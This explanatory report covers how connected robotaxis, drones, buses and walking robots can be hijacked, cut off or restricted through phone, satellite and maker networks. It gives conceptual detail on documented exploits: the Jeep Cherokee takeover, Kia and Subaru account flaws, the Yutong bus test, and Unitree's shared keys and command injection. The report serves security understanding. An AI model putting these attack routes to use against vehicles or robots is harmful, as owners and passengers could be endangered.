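# Connecting AI systems to phone and satellite networks: hijacking, outages and remote control

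## How AI-enabled machines depend on networks

Robotaxis, delivery drones, household robots and satellites increasingly run on artificial intelligence, and many of them carry enough computing power to see, steer and balance without help. They still stay connected to a phone network, a satellite service or their maker's servers. Owners use that connection to supervise the machines, send them to work and repair their software. It also gives criminals, network operators and governments a way to seize the machines, cut them off or limit what they can do.

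A robotaxi may come to a street where traffic cones and a parked lorry leave no obvious way through. Its driving software, which runs on computers in the car, slows the car down and sends a request for help. The car's modem sends camera images by radio to a mobile carrier's mast, and they cross the carrier's network and the internet to reach the back end, the servers on which the company keeps its accounts, collects data from the fleet and issues commands. The back end passes the request to an available human agent, perhaps in another country. The agent looks at the images and suggests a path around the lorry, and the suggestion returns to the car by the same route. *Fleet response* (Waymo, 2024) compares this to phoning a friend in a quiz show. The car's software keeps working on the problem while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it finds a solution without the agent's help.

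A delivery drone far from any mast uses a small terminal to send the image up to a satellite, which relays it to a ground station. From there it travels over the internet to the operator's back end. Castanon Remy, Ear and colleagues, in *SoK*, distinguish the data a satellite relays, such as the drone's image, from the commands that keep the satellite powered and pointed the right way. Those commands come from a mission control centre, whose staff may log in remotely. The drone's operator depends entirely on these commands but has no say over them.

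### What travels over the link

Machines send telemetry, meaning readings such as position, battery charge and faults. They receive commands (a new destination, an order to unlock a door) and over-the-air updates, which replace their software through the network. Some ask humans for help. Some also send speech, text or pictures to an AI model that is too large to run on board, and wait for its answer. For a machine that otherwise drives or flies itself, the loss of each has roughly these effects:

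| What the link carries | Gone for a second | Gone for an hour | Gone for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | No effect on the machine | The operator no longer knows where it is | Wear and faults build up unseen |
| Commands | It continues with its last order | It finishes the job and waits | It does no useful work |
| Human help | It waits | If stuck, it stays put until staff arrive | Service shrinks to easy routes |
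| Answers from a remote AI model | A pause in conversation, but too long if the model guides movement | It loses that ability, such as understanding speech | As after an hour |
| Over-the-air updates | No effect | Usually no effect | Known security flaws stay open |

A car that a person steers from afar cannot spare even the second. At 50 km/h it covers 14 metres in that time.

### Advice or steering

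The industry distinguishes remote assistance, in which a human answers the machine's questions while it keeps driving, from teleoperation, in which the human steers directly. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American developers which of the two they use. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote for the truck developer Aurora that its staff can only make suggestions, and that nobody inside or outside the company can steer, brake or accelerate a truck remotely. Tesla wrote that, as a last resort, its operators may take over a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at no more than 10 mph. Waymo wrote that it does not use remote drivers, but it also described a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, which staff had used only in training.

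The line between remote assistance and remote driving is less clear than the terms suggest. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a car which is always "in charge" of the driving may still leave part of it to a human. He has a point, since choosing a way around an obstacle is part of driving. The distinction still matters for security. By the companies' own descriptions, an intruder using a remote agent's stolen account could at worst mislead an Aurora truck, but might be able to make a Tesla car move.

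All seven companies said their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey doubts this in *Remote Back Seat Operators* because federal investigators found that a Waymo car acted on wrong information from an agent.

The same office collected figures for delay. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, reported one-way delays of 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. Nuro reported 200. At Motional, data took 300 milliseconds to travel from car to agent and 80 to travel back. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. A car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in 300 milliseconds, so the delay matters far more when someone is steering the car remotely than when they are choosing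 a route for a car that has already stopped.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median delay of 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad, who work in the Philippines. Waymo says distance matters much less than the layout of the network, while the senator's office says the company's own figures prove otherwise. Both are partly right. The Philippines are some 11,000 km from California, and light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so distance alone accounts for at least 55 of the extra 100 milliseconds.

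Staffing may be the tighter limit. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or more than 40 cars per agent. That is enough as long as few cars need help at once.

### Masts and satellites

A mobile mast serves an area from a few hundred metres to some tens of kilometres across, and the radio link typically adds tens of milliseconds of delay. Coverage is dense in cities, patchy in the countryside and absent at sea. National carriers run the masts under government licences. They point their antennas at people on the ground, so the network suits drones poorly. A drone at height can pick up many masts at once, which brings more interference and more handovers from one mast to the next. The US aviation regulator tested drones on a mobile network with the company Skyward and recorded interference, handovers, signal strength at different altitudes,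 delay and the time before a link counted as lost (FAA, 2024).

Satellites reach where masts do not, and their height sets a minimum delay that no engineering can remove. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, 299,792 km a second. Low-Earth-orbit constellations, in which hundreds or thousands of satellites work as one network, often fly at about 550 km:

- 550 ÷ 299,792 = 0.0018 seconds, or 1.8 milliseconds from the ground to the satellite
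- 3.7 milliseconds up and down again
- 7.3 milliseconds for a question and its answer

A geostationary satellite circles at 35,786 km above the equator:

- 35,786 ÷ 299,792 = 0.119 seconds, or 119 milliseconds from the ground to the satellite
- 239 milliseconds up and down again
- 477 milliseconds for a question and its answer

These figures assume a satellite directly overhead and leave out delays from processing and ground cables. A single trip through a low-orbit satellite uses very little of the 300 milliseconds at which remote driving may become dangerous, but one through a geostationary satellite uses most of it, even without those delays.

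A satellite in the high orbit circles the Earth once a day, so it stays above the same spot. It has a line of sight to as much as 42 per cent of the Earth's surface, and three or four such satellites cover nearly everything except the polar regions. A satellite at 550 km has a line of sight to 4 per cent at most and passes out of a user's view within minutes, so the low-orbit constellations need many satellites and a terminal has to keep switching between them.

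Satellite services also differ in who controls them. *SOK* (Pavur and Martinovic, 2020) describes how, in traditional services, separate organisations often handle the satellite, its communications and its ground stations, while the company that sells the service may only lease radio capacity. Any one of these parties could compromise the others. In a constellation such as SpaceX's Starlink, one company owns the satellites, runs the network and decides what each terminal may do. The customer is exposed to fewer weak partners but depends much more on that company.

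Operators can also combine links. According to Autonomy Global's *Bridging Sky and Space*, the satellite company Viasat offers drones a service that works alongside mobile networks, so that the satellite connection keeps the aircraft under control when the mobile one drops. Viasat's pitch to emergency services, as reported in Autonomy Global's *Always On, When Seconds Matter*, is that crews should not have to plan flights around masts. Viasat is selling the service, but the principle is sound if the two links fail separately. If both depend on the same back end, a fault there will cut off both.

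### One flaw, many machines

Each connection also gives outsiders another place to attack. Security engineers call the total the attack surface. The glossary entry *attack surface* by NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. An attacker can target a car without a radio through its doors, its diagnostic socket and whatever its sensors can pick up. If the car has a modem, the attacker no longer needs to stand next to it. The customer's app adds a login, the back end adds staff accounts and web interfaces, the update service adds a way to replace the car's software, and a voice assistant adds any speech within earshot.

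A machine that uses a satellite link also depends on the ground segment, the stations, servers and software on Earth that run the network. Castanon Remy and colleagues reviewed 87 academic papers and concluded that the most effective way to attack a satellite is through the ground segment, though they left out incidents known only from press or industry reports, which lacked technical detail. A backup satellite link therefore makes an outage less likely but gives attackers another way in.

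Encryption and access controls protect part of the chain. Waymo encrypts the traffic between its cars and its support systems and requires both ends to prove their identity. May Mobility has controls that block expired or unauthorised commands, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, uses a private wireless network that admits only its own devices, according to their letters to the senator. None of this stops an intruder inside the back end, because commands from there carry valid credentials. Aurora and Waymo would say that their vehicles reject unsafe suggestions whoever sends them. But an over-the-air update can replace the software that rejects them, so whoever controls the update service has more control than any agent does.

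An attacker who finds a remaining weakness in a fleet can use it against many machines without repeating the hard work. A maker installs the same software on every unit, so all the units share its flaws. If they also share a cryptographic key, someone who takes one robot apart and extracts the key has it for the rest. If the back end fails to check whether users own the machines they are addressing, one ordinary customer account may be enough to reach thousands of strangers' devices.

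Satellites used to avoid this problem because they were costly, complicated and mostly different from one another. Pavur and Martinovic expect that protection to fade as builders use off-the-shelf parts and operators launch constellations of thousands of identical craft. They also cite a warning that fixes may not scale as well as attacks, because a flaw in a common part can need a different patch in each custom system that uses it. A robotaxi company, by contrast, can fix its whole fleet overnight with a single update, though a faulty update would spread just as fast.

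### When control changes hands or disappears

Trouble on these links takes three forms. An outsider can take control of the machine. The link can fail because of a power cut, a software fault or an attack on the network, leaving nobody able to control the machine remotely. Or the company or government that legitimately runs the network or the fleet can limit or redirect the machines. In October 2026, for example, SpaceX capped the speed at which its military Starshield service works on Ukrainian drones, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

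Hijacking, outages and deliberate restrictions need mostly different remedies. Strict checks on who is sending a command keep outsiders from taking control, but they don't help in an outage. A second carrier helps in an outage, but it doesn't protect against a restriction if the same government can give orders to both carriers. A user's defences against the legitimate operator are contracts, rival suppliers and machines that need the link less. A storm, a jammer and a deliberate cut-off can look identical from on board the machine, because messages stop arriving in all three cases.

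Designers must decide in advance what a machine will do if it loses its network connection, usually without knowing what will cause the loss. They can have it stop, return or carry on alone. Anyone able to break the connection can trigger whichever response the designers chose.

Most robotaxi companies have their cars stop when they lose the connection to remote guidance. Waymo's cars keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Motional's and Nuro's also bring themselves to a safe state. Markey's office points out that this assumes a car can get off the road without the guidance it has just lost. The concern is fair, because a car that was waiting for an answer had already met something it was unsure about. A stationary car can also block a junction or a fire engine, and it is a different kind of problem when many cars stop at once, as robotaxis did in Wuhan.

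A drone stops by hovering or circling, which uses up its battery. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, lists six settings for a lost data link: do nothing, hold position, return, land, switch off the motors or terminate the flight. The drone maker DeltaQuad warns in *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* that if the operator disables the response to a lost link and then pauses the aircraft in mid-air, it will hold there after losing the link until the connection returns or the battery runs low.

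Drones are commonly set to return home, and DeltaQuad notes that many local rules require it. But the aircraft has to know where it is, and a jammer that blocks the command link may also block satellite navigation. Home may also no longer be the right place to go, and in a war a returning drone can lead an enemy to its crew. A drone with this setting also won't always return. When several faults occur at once, the autopilot takes the most severe of the responses its owner has chosen, according to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, so a drone set to return after one fault and land after another will land wherever it is if both occur.

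A machine that carries on alone when it loses its connection is the hardest to disable by jamming, and it does not strand its passengers or drop its parcel in a field. However, it is following old instructions. If the police have since closed the road, or an air ambulance needs the airspace, nobody can send it new ones, and its owner cannot call it back.

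## A car taken over through the mobile network: the Jeep Cherokee and what followed

The best-documented takeover of a car through a phone network involved a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. The car could not drive itself, but it had a parking assistant that turned the steering wheel and a collision-prevention system that applied the brakes, so the steering and brakes had to accept messages from a computer. In 2015 the American security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that an intruder could send such messages too.

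Carmakers had some warning from 2010, when researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego showed that anyone who could put messages on a car's internal network could stop the engine and interfere with the brakes. Critics replied that such an attacker would already need to be in the car and might as well cut a cable. A year later, the same researchers carried out an attack remotely, but they did not name the car or publish the details. Miller and Valasek then controlled functions of a Ford and a Toyota through a wired connection. Toyota responded that the industry was focused on wireless attacks from outside the car, and that it believed its systems were secure against them. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes how they answered that objection by attacking an unmodified Jeep remotely. They chose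 the Jeep after comparing the designs of many vehicles, because it had a large attack surface, a simple internal layout and many functions under computer control.

### From a phone to the steering

The hackers got in through the Jeep's entertainment unit, which combined the radio, navigation, a Wi-Fi hotspot and a mobile connection through the American carrier Sprint. One program in the unit passed messages between its other programs and could also run commands. It accepted commands from outside the car as well as inside, without checking who sent them.

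The researchers first reached this program through the hotspot, which had a range of about 32 metres and cost owners extra. Next they used a femtocell, a miniature mast that carriers supply to customers with poor reception at home, because they assumed that Sprint's own masts would block traffic between customers' devices. Those masts did not block it, so Valasek, in Pittsburgh, could reach the Jeep in St. Louis, some 900 km away. An attacker needed a device on Sprint's network, such as a cheap phone, and could not get in from the wider internet.

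This gave them root access, meaning full control of the entertainment unit's operating system. They could locate the car, change the heating, turn up the music and put a picture on the screen. They could not yet affect the driving, because the chip running the entertainment software had no way to send messages on the network that carries steering and brake commands.

A second chip in the same unit was connected to the car's internal network. The first chip could replace the second chip's firmware (its built-in software), and the second chip did not check for a cryptographic signature showing that the firmware came from the maker. Miller and Valasek installed a version that passed on any messages they sent. Figuring out how the original firmware worked took them several weeks, longer than any other part of the project.

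### What they could do at which speed

Some messages, such as those for the indicators, door locks and rev counter, worked at any speed. The more dangerous functions depended on diagnostic messages, which mechanics use for tests and which most of the car's control units ignore above roughly 5 to 10 mph. Below that speed, the researchers could stop the engine, disable the brakes and turn the steering wheel.

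The Jeep also had a partial defence that an earlier test car, a Toyota Prius, lacked. When forged braking messages contradicted the genuine ones, the Prius's brakes followed whichever came more often, whereas the Jeep's collision-prevention and parking systems switched themselves off when messages conflicted. Miller and Valasek got round this for the steering by first silencing the genuine parking unit, which again they could do only at low speed. They made little effort to get past this limit because their main interest was getting into the car from a distance, but they noted that an attacker who could forge the speed reading might manage it.

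The attack was still dangerous at motorway speed, because a driver who loses power among fast lorries can be killed even if the brakes and steering work. Andy Greenberg, a journalist at *Wired*, drove the Jeep on Interstate 64 while the two researchers tampered with its dashboard and transmission. *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (Schneier, 2015) quotes his account, in which a lorry narrowly missed him before he rolled down an exit ramp and got the transmission back by turning the ignition off and on. Schneier also writes that hackers could disable the brakes just by knowing a car's network address, but he omits that this worked only at low speed.

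Miller and Valasek demonstrated the full attack on one Jeep, which they owned. To see how many other cars were exposed, they searched Sprint's network and received responses from 2,695 vehicles, covering 16 combinations of model and year, from the Dodge Viper to heavy Ram trucks. They did not break into any of these vehicles, so the search showed that strangers could contact the entertainment units but did not show what an intruder could do to the brakes.

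Only 21 vehicles turned up twice, which suggested that the search had found a small part of a large population. Biologists use the same reasoning to count animals: if few of the animals they catch already carry a tag, there must be many more out there. The formula the researchers used gives:

- 2,694 × 2,694 ÷ 19 ≈ 382,000 vehicles, give or take 89,000

The 2,694 is one less than the number of vehicles found, and the 19 is two less than the number of repeats. The later recall covered about 1.4 million vehicles, almost four times the estimate. One likely reason for the gap is that a search finds only cars that are switched on. Cars that are driven often turn up more than once, and the extra repeats lower the estimate.

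The flaw was also wormable, meaning one compromised car could have searched for others and infected them without human help. The researchers pointed this out, begged readers not to try it and did not build a worm themselves.

### Why one change at Sprint protected the cars

Fiat Chrysler already knew about the opening. Its American company, FCA US, wrote in a chronology for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that an outside tester had found it in January 2014 (FCA US, 2015). Someone had left a port, a numbered entrance for network traffic, open by mistake. The supplier closed it on cars that left the factory from July 2014. Valasek and Miller told the company about the exposed program in October 2014, and in May 2015 they told it that the program was open to the mobile network, but owners of older cars got no fix until July 2015.

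On 16 July 2015 the company released new software, which owners had to download and install or get from a dealer. *Wired* published its article on 21 July. On 23 July (24 July according to Valasek and Miller), after a trial in one market, Sprint began blocking traffic to the open port nationwide. The cars kept all their services, and owners did not have to do anything.

NHTSA still asked for a formal recall. Fiat Chrysler agreed to one but denied that the flaw was legally a defect, and argued that Sprint had already removed the known long-range risk. The repair figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) show why it was wise to have both the recall and Sprint's block. By late October 2015, three months after the recall began, 537,305 of 1,416,376 vehicles had the fix, or 38 per cent. Sprint's block was the main protection against a distant attacker for most of the rest, some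 870,000 cars. The repaired share reached 68 per cent in January 2016 and nearly 99 per cent in July 2017.

The block worked because every long-range message to these cars had to cross Sprint's network, and the cars did not need that port for anything their owners used. The block did not repair the cars, so an attacker close by could still have used Wi-Fi or a femtocell. A further block on 27 July dealt with the short-range weaknesses, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), the report that closed the regulator's investigation. A carrier in this position could protect or disconnect a whole fleet in a day.

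There is no evidence that anyone used the flaw to attack a driver. NHTSA examined 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking, 26 of which arrived after the *Wired* article. Most concerned the radio, navigation or air conditioning. Three described engine stalls and one described sudden acceleration, but none involved the steering and braking effects that the researchers had shown. NHTSA could not confirm hacking in any of the cases. This does not rule out an attack, because an intruder might leave few traces, but the timing suggests that many owners read the news and then suspected hacking when they had ordinary faults.

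### Getting in through the maker's accounts

The Jeep attack took expertise in chips, firmware and one model's internal messages. Nine years later, Sam Curry and four other researchers needed none of that expertise to unlock and start a Kia. *Hacking Kia* describes a tool they built that could gain access to a car from its licence plate in about 30 seconds. The tool registered them as the car's owner in Kia's back end, which let them send the car genuine commands.

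They started with the website and app for owners, where they had found flaws before, and then moved to the website for dealers, which let them register as dealers the same way customers register as owners. The back end then gave them a dealer's powers, including looking up owners and changing who controlled a car. The real owner received no notice, and the attack worked whether or not the owner had an active subscription to Kia's online services.

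In November 2024, Curry and Shubham Shah found a similar problem at Subaru, whose connected-car service, Starlink, is unrelated to SpaceX's satellite network. According to Curry's *Hacking Subaru*, the customer app was well protected, so they looked for websites that Subaru's staff used. One of these let a stranger take over an employee's account and use it to take over almost any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan.

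| | Kia | Subaru |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check | Whether a new dealer account belonged to a dealer | Whether the person resetting an employee's password was that employee; the server also did not enforce the second login step |
| Enough to find a victim | A licence plate | A licence plate, phone number, email address, or surname and postcode |
| Commands to the car | Locate, lock, unlock, start, stop, horn and lights; cameras on some models | Locate, lock, unlock, start and stop |
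| Personal data | Name, phone number, email and home address | The same kinds of data, plus emergency contacts, the car's PIN and a year of past locations |
| Not among the powers Curry lists | Steering, braking, acceleration | Steering, braking, acceleration, full card numbers |
| From report to fix | About two months | 16 hours |

What an intruder could do to a Kia also depended on the car's age and equipment. On many models from before 2020, the intruder could only locate the car, and on some could do nothing.

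These flaws gave less control over any one car than the Jeep attack did, but they exposed far more cars. They could have helped a thief or a stalker. Curry downloaded about 1,600 locations for his mother's 2023 Impreza, accurate to within five metres, which showed nearly everywhere she had started the engine in a year. He also unlocked a friend's car, with her permission, and she received no notification. Both companies fixed the flaws before he published, and he reports that nobody had exploited either one maliciously. Kia confirmed this for its own flaw.

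A block like Sprint's would not have stopped these commands, because they came from the maker's own servers over the usual route. But Kia and Subaru each corrected the software on their servers, which protected every car from that flaw at once without owners having to install anything.

The fix left the employees' powers in place. Curry points out that an 18-year-old Subaru employee in Texas can look up the billing details of a driver in California as part of routine work, so doing it sets off no alarm. Companies can reduce the risk of misuse by giving staff access only to the cars they are dealing with and telling owners whenever someone new gains control, though neither precaution helps much if the company itself is the threat.

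### When the maker holds the controls

Ruter runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus. In 2025 it had two electric buses driven into a mine, where rock blocked outside signals, so that specialists could study the buses' connections. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL.

According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, Yutong had direct access to each of its buses for over-the-air updates and diagnostics, while VDL could not update its bus over the air. The Yutong bus's mobile connection, through a Romanian SIM card, also gave access to the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The testers also found flaws in an update platform used by Yutong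 and other companies, and the platform's provider has since fixed them.

Some accounts went further. *Fortune* (2025) reported that the test showed the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely. Ruter described only how someone could get access to the buses and what they could then do, which is weaker evidence than stopping a bus in a test. *Fortune* also reported that Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, had not heard from the authorities of any case in which someone had deactivated a bus.

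Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that no physical connection links the communications unit to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that it updates only comfort, display and diagnostic functions, with the operator's approval. But Yutong's answer does not mention the battery and power supply, which were Ruter's concern, and a bus without power stops even if nobody can reach its brakes remotely. Ruter also describes the updates as autonomous. Neither company has published enough technical detail to settle the matter. Ruter's account deserves more weight on what the bus can receive, because its specialists had access to the vehicle and Yutong has a commercial interest in selling buses. The Jeep is another reason for caution, because its entertainment chip also had no direct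 way to send driving commands until the researchers changed the firmware of the chip next to it.

Ruter thought this bus would be easy to protect, because only one connection led to its critical functions. It began building a firewall and a way to delay incoming signals, so that staff could examine an update before it reached the bus. Ruter's *How we work with preparedness and security* (2026) reports that the delay is now in place and that more vehicles will be tested. It also corrects Ruter's earlier statement that the cameras had no internet connection. They do send images over the internet, but only to the operators, through equipment added after the bus left the factory.

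Taking out the SIM card became a popular suggestion in Norway, but Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) point out in *ITS Norway mener* that nobody demonstrated this in the mine. Tjomsland worked on the test, and the two say the testers only proposed disconnecting the whole communications module, with trials of such measures to follow in autumn 2026. A modern vehicle may also have Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, a satellite receiver or a SIM built into a chip where few people would look for it. This casts some doubt on Ruter's confidence about its single connection, though Ruter was describing one fairly simple bus. Its specialists compared today's buses to a car from 2016 and expected the risk to grow as buses gain driver assistance and later become self-driving.

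The VDL bus avoided this risk because it cannot receive remote updates. But that also means that if someone finds a serious flaw in it, mechanics may have to fix each bus separately, and as the Jeep recall showed, that can take a long time.

### Rules on security and rules on origin

One regulatory response to these risks is UN Regulation 155, which dates from 2020 and covers how carmakers manage security. A carmaker must show an approval authority that it can identify risks throughout a vehicle's life, including those from suppliers, and that it can test its defences, detect attacks and respond to them. It needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for this management system and a separate approval for each vehicle type. It must also report to the authority at least once a year. The regulation applies to cars, vans, lorries and buses. The European Union has required it for new vehicle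 types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. Japan also applies it. The United States does not, and lets carmakers certify their own vehicles.

The regulation requires makers to address attacks through their servers, so it covers account flaws. But compliance depends mostly on a company's procedures, and sound procedures can still miss a simple mistake. Japan was already applying the regulation when Curry and Shah found that they could reach Subarus there through a staff website.

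The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, published in January 2025, bans imports and sales involving two kinds of technology when their suppliers have sufficient ties to China or Russia: the systems that connect a car to the outside world, and the software that lets it drive itself. The software ban begins with model year 2027, so it applies to new cars now on sale in the United States. The ban on communications hardware begins with model year 2030. From model year 2027, carmakers under Chinese or Russian ownership or control also may not sell cars with these systems, even if they build the cars in the United States, unless the department grants an exception. The rule excludes vehicles above 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it does not cover Yutong's city buses.

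Norway is considering its own limits. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo* reports that 305 of Ruter's 1,401 buses were built in China and that Oslo has ordered another 76. By 2033, about 60 per cent of the country's buses could come from states with which Norway has no security cooperation unless it takes new measures, and the government is considering a cap on Chinese buses, according to Solberg's *Regjeringen vurderer maksgrense for kinesiske busser* (2026). Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026) reports that the government has also proposed security guidance for public buyers and an exemption from the requirement to buy zero-emission buses when security requires it, on which it took comments until 19 November 2026. In Denmark, Movia plans to tighten its security, according to Hemmer-Hansen's *Norske forskere kørte en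 kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (2026).

The best argument for rules based on origin is that ordinary security checks cannot stop the legitimate maker. A signature proves that an update comes from Yutong, but it gives no protection if Yutong is acting on orders from its government. Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. Inspecting the bus beforehand is not enough either, because the next update can change what it does. Breivik and Tjomsland add that Norway wrote its purchasing requirements when buyers assumed they could trust their suppliers. The risk matters more for buses than for most vehicles because Norway would use them to evacuate people in a war.

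But such rules do nothing about the flaws in the Jeep, the Kias and the Subarus, whose makers were American, Korean and Japanese. Criminals can exploit those flaws regardless of diplomatic relations. Makers outside China also offer remote updates, and Sustainable Bus points out that Mercedes does so on a new bus. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* reports that a Danish review found no documented security gap specific to Chinese buses, although a search for flaws would not settle whether a buyer can trust a maker whose access works as designed. Excluding suppliers also reduces competition, and under Norway's proposal it could lead to more diesel buses, which would still carry the risk because modern diesel vehicles run on software too.

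Limits on which countries vehicles come from make sense where a government could not cope with losing many vehicles at once. Capping any one country's share would provide much of the same protection at a lower cost than a ban. But such limits are a poor substitute for security rules that apply to every maker. Buyers can also demand that a bus keep running after they cut its link to the manufacturer, and that they decide when it takes an update. Ruter's delay in installing updates is a step towards that control, but its usefulness depends on what staff can learn from the updates they hold back. Breivik and Tjomsland note that makers encrypt the update process and treat it as their intellectual property. Buses also run without a security fix while the operator examines it.

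## Walking robots taken over by radio: Unitree and Ghost Robotics

A new walking robot usually has no keyboard, so its owner sends it the Wi-Fi password from a phone over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link that works before the robot has any other connection. The owner may need this link only once, but on several robots from the Chinese company Unitree it stayed open after setup, and people nearby could use it to take full control of the robots.

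Unitree sells four-legged robots for a few thousand dollars and a humanoid, the G1, for about $20,000. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, says researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. Other makers' robots may therefore have fewer known flaws because researchers have had fewer chances to examine them, not because they are safer.

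### UniPwn and the shared keys

On 20 September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a group of flaws that let an intruder gain root access to Unitree's four-legged Go2 and B2 robots and its humanoid G1 and H1. IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public attack on a commercial humanoid.

The robots encrypted their setup messages, but Unitree had built the same keys into the firmware of every robot, and Makris had posted them on X in July. A robot accepted any sender whose message contained a fixed word, so anyone with the keys could pass as an authorised user. The software also failed to check whether the Wi-Fi name and password it received contained commands. If they did, the robot ran those commands when it tried to join the network.

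The command ran with root access because the program that restarts the Wi-Fi connection had root access. A single Bluetooth message was therefore enough to take full control of a Unitree robot. Miller and Valasek, by contrast, had needed weeks to get from the Jeep's entertainment unit to its steering, because there was a second chip between them.

The example that Makris and Finisterre published only restarts the robot. Makris told the magazine that an attacker could instead install hidden software that starts up with the robot, copies its data and stops the owner from installing new firmware. He was worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2. He says they ignored his attempts to warn them.

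The researchers called UniPwn wormable because a compromised robot could use its own Bluetooth radio to find other Unitree robots in range and repeat the attack on them. Since the robots all used the same keys, the attack could spread without the internet or human help.

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025. Unitree stopped responding in July, and the researchers published before the flaws were fixed. Publication informs criminals as well as owners, but Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) defends it as a way to warn people and point out workarounds when a maker does not act. Nine days after they published, Unitree wrote on LinkedIn that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon. It also wrote that it had started work as soon as it learned of the problems, which is hard to reconcile with a first report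 in May.

Makris had earlier found a backdoor in an older model, the Go1, and he asks whether Unitree introduces such flaws on purpose or through sloppy development. UniPwn looks more like the result of sloppy development, because Unitree can already change a robot's software through over-the-air updates and would gain little from a flaw that anyone nearby can also use.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in a public database of security flaws, lists firmware up to version 1.1.8 on the Go2 and 1.4.4 on the G1 as vulnerable. Posch (2026), in *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs*, reports that Benn Jordan, who makes videos about technology, could still run commands on a Unitree robot dog through its Wi-Fi password field in spring 2026. She does not give the firmware version, so Jordan's robot may never have received the update.

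Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to connect these robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network and to disable Bluetooth. He says "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real," so few owners will manage to disable Bluetooth.

### What the G1 sends to China

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a paper from Alias Robotics, reports that the G1 connects to servers in China within seconds of starting up and stays connected for as long as it runs. Every 300 seconds, it sends a report on its physical state, its surroundings and how it is operating. The owner receives no notice of this and has not consented. Another program on the robot receives commands and over-the-air updates.

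*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* describes the G1 as a mobile surveillance system, though robotaxi companies collect similar telemetry. CIIRC's *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, lists equipment the robot could use for surveillance, including a depth camera, a laser scanner and four microphones. But a status report every five minutes is not evidence that the robot sends pictures or sound off-site.

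This distinction has faded as the story has spread. IEEE Spectrum wrote that the data "could potentially include" audio, images and spatial data. Eight months later, Recorded Future, which sells intelligence on security threats, listed the covert transmission of all three to China as something researchers had demonstrated, in *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026). According to Posch, Jordan also saw suspicious traffic from his robot dog to Chinese servers. This independently supports the claim that Unitree's robots contact China, but not any claim about what they send.

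Unitree's LinkedIn statement mentions "network-related issues", but the part IEEE Spectrum quotes does not address the telemetry. For a police force or a laboratory, the updates the robot receives over this connection matter at least as much as the data it sends, because Unitree can use an update to change what the machine does, as Yutong can with Ruter's bus.

### Messages inside the Go2

A robot dog runs separate programs for walking, seeing and communicating with the owner's app, and these programs constantly exchange messages. The Go2 uses a common messaging system called DDS for this. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two ways that Laflamme and another researcher, Ruikai, gained root access through DDS. They found the first flaw two days after their Go2 arrived in October 2025.

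One of the Go2's programs runs short action scripts, such as a sequence of moves an owner has put together. It accepted scripts without a login from anyone who could reach the messaging system, and ran them with root access. When Unitree asked the two researchers to try the attack on newer firmware, it failed because Unitree had hidden the message channels they had used. But the program behind those channels had not changed, and the same day the researchers found a way to reach it through the owner's phone. They altered an action saved in the Unitree app, and the robot ran the altered action without checking it.

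In both demonstrations, the planted script ran when someone pressed a button on the robot's handheld controller. An intruder could therefore plant the script and leave, and the owner would later run it without knowing.

Unitree handled this report much better than the one about UniPwn. It answered within a day, reproduced both flaws in November and opened an official channel for such reports on 19 November. Laflamme praises its security staff, although he thinks there are too few of them. Unitree's one serious lapse was letting out a private link to the researchers' technical report. A researcher at a Chinese security lab posted the link on X in early November, months before a fix was ready. He took it down when the researchers asked, and Laflamme believes he had made an honest mistake.

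Unitree released its patches in version 1.1.13 on 24 February 2026, and Laflamme published his account two days later. He writes that the education models will probably keep the first flaw "due to the nature and requirements of that offering". Universities buy these models to program them, which gives Unitree a reason to leave the messaging system open. This only partly explains the decision, because a login would let students in and keep strangers out.

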